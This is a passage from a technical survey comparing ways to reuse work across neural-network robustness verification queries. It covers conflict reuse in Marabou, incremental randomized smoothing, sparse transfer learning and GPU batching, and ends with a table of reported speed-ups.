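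Conflicts therefore carry over from larger regions to smaller ones, and from stricter properties to weaker ones. A conflict found while trying to prove that class y leads by at least 1 also applies when trying to prove that y leads at all, but not the other way round. Conflicts are useful when the larger query failed or ran out of time, since a proof of the larger query would also prove the smaller one.

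Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou, a complete verifier. At each node of the tree, a SAT solver (a program that works out the consequences of yes-or-no constraints) combines the stored conflicts with the splits made so far. It may rule out the case or fix the states of more neurons.

They tested three tasks:

- **Finding the largest safe noise level.** A binary search runs the verifier at many values of ε, and each query inherits conflicts from all earlier queries with a larger ε. On MNIST, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.
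- **Splitting the input region.** When a query runs out of time, the verifier cuts its region in half, and both halves inherit the conflicts. On 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, the speed-up was 1.92.
- **Explaining a decision.** The verifier looks for a small set of pixels that guarantees the class whatever the other pixels do. The average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2, and that was on the 70 images out of 1,000 where there were any conflicts to reuse.

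In the third task, the search moves on to a different group of pixels after each success. The queries before and after the move don't refine each other, so they can't share conflicts. Queries about two patches at different positions can't share conflicts either, but the patches' shapes at a hidden layer can fit inside one template. With sparse pixel changes, some queries could share conflicts. When a verifier replaces a failed set of 20 pixels with smaller sets inside it, each smaller query refines the failed one and could inherit its conflicts, though Elsaleh and colleagues did not test this.

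### When the certificate is statistical

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about a smoothed classifier built from the network, not about the network itself. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common class. If one class is common enough, no change to the image below a certain Euclidean length can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Because the guarantee rests on a sample, it has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

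*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) reuses the samples from one network to certify a modified version of it. Suppose the original network assigns class y to at least 90% of the noisy copies of an input, and the two networks disagree on at most 1%. The modified network then assigns y to at least 89%. The certified radius falls only from 1.28σ to 1.23σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

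The saving comes from estimating only the disagreement. A share near 1% varies much less from sample to sample than one near 90%, so about a ninth as many samples give the same standard error. The chance of a wrong certificate is at most the sum of the chances that each of the two estimates is wrong.

In *Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues instead reduce the time per sample. They fine-tune a network for a new task but change only a small share of its weights. If a layer's weights W change by D, its new result for the same input v is Wv + Dv. The verifier has already stored Wv, and Dv is quick to compute because most of D is zero. This works only if the old and new tasks use the same images.

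From the second layer on, the layer's input also changes, from v to v′, so the exact result is Wv + W(v′ − v) + Dv′. Li and colleagues describe adding only Dv′ to the stored Wv. If their program also omits W(v′ − v), its certificates apply to an approximation of the fine-tuned network.

The method also certifies fewer inputs. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning every weight gave a verified accuracy of 61.2%. Changing only 8% of the weights, in whole channels, cut verification time by 72.8% but reduced verified accuracy to 57.6%. Changing 1% the same way cut verification time by 92.1% and reduced verified accuracy to 53.4%. Templates don't involve this trade-off, because they leave the network and its training unchanged.

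### Running all the queries at once on a GPU

A simpler way to save time is to run many queries together. All 729 patch queries on an MNIST image pass through the same layers, so a program can stack their boxes or zonotopes and multiply them all by a layer's weights in one operation, which a GPU does very quickly. Batching doesn't depend on template matches, so it works just as well on networks where templates fail.

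It could also mean that, on small workloads, templates take more time to build than they save. Suppose a GPU can run all 729 queries through the network in about the time it takes to run one. The search for a template takes 5 to 10 trial proofs, one after another, so it would take several times as long as running all the queries. The verifier could shorten the search by trying several noise levels in one batch, but the search would still take about as long as the queries themselves.

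A verifier could combine the two methods on large workloads. With 300 generators and layers of 200 neurons, 75,000 zonotopes take up 18 GB in single precision, so the verifier has to process them in several batches. It could run each batch up to the template layer, drop the queries that match a template, and replace them with queries from the next batch. The GPU would then do less work in the later layers.

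None of the template studies compares templates with batching, although Das and colleagues used a machine with an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The reported times suggest that batching could save a lot of time. On the fully connected MNIST networks, DeepZ took about 6 to 8 milliseconds per query without templates. Propagating a zonotope with 500 generators through even nine layers of 500 neurons takes only about a billion multiplications, which an A100 can do in roughly 0.1 milliseconds at peak speed. Real programs run well below peak speed, but even at a tenth of that speed, batching would save more time than FastCert did with its best speed-up of 2.10.

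The comparison is also missing for complete verifiers. Zhang and colleagues found that αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier designed for GPUs, was rarely much faster than plain branch and bound, but the machine they describe has 60 virtual processors and no GPU. Tree reuse should combine well with batching because the old leaves are all available at the start, so the verifier can analyse them together.

### The methods side by side

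| Method | What changes | What is reused | Guarantee | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates made for each image | Patch position, changed pixels or angle | Safe region at a hidden layer | Proof from an incomplete verifier | Up to 2.9 times as fast as DeepZ; slower on some networks |
| FANC | Network, with many queries per image | Widened templates, proved again | Proof from an incomplete verifier | 0.99 to 2.35 times as fast as DeepZ, end to end |
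| Templates from training images | Image | Joined regions at a hidden layer | Proof from an incomplete verifier | 1.21 times as fast, without the hours of preparation |
| IVAN | Network, with hard queries | Search tree and split order | Proof or counterexample | 1.25 to 4.43 times as fast as branch and bound on quantised image classifiers |
| Olive | Network, with likely counterexamples | Search tree, most suspicious leaves first | Proof or counterexample | 1.7 to 36 times as fast as branch and bound |
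| Elsaleh and colleagues | Smaller region or weaker property | Conflicts | Proof or counterexample | 1.35 and 1.92 times as fast as Marabou |
| *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* | Network | Samples | Statistical, for the smoothed classifier | Fewer new samples |
| Li and colleagues | A small share of the weights | Stored layer results | Statistical, for the smoothed classifier | 73% less time for 3.6 points of verified accuracy |
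| GPU batching | Any of these | Nothing | Same as the verifier's | Not compared with templates |

The gains in the last column can't be ranked, because they are measured against very different baselines. Some figures include the preparation and others leave it out, and several studies used queries or networks that suit their method. For example, Zhang and colleagues set the noise for each image so that the original tree would be large enough to be worth reusing. The columns for what changes and which guarantee holds are therefore more useful for choosing a method than the size of the gain.
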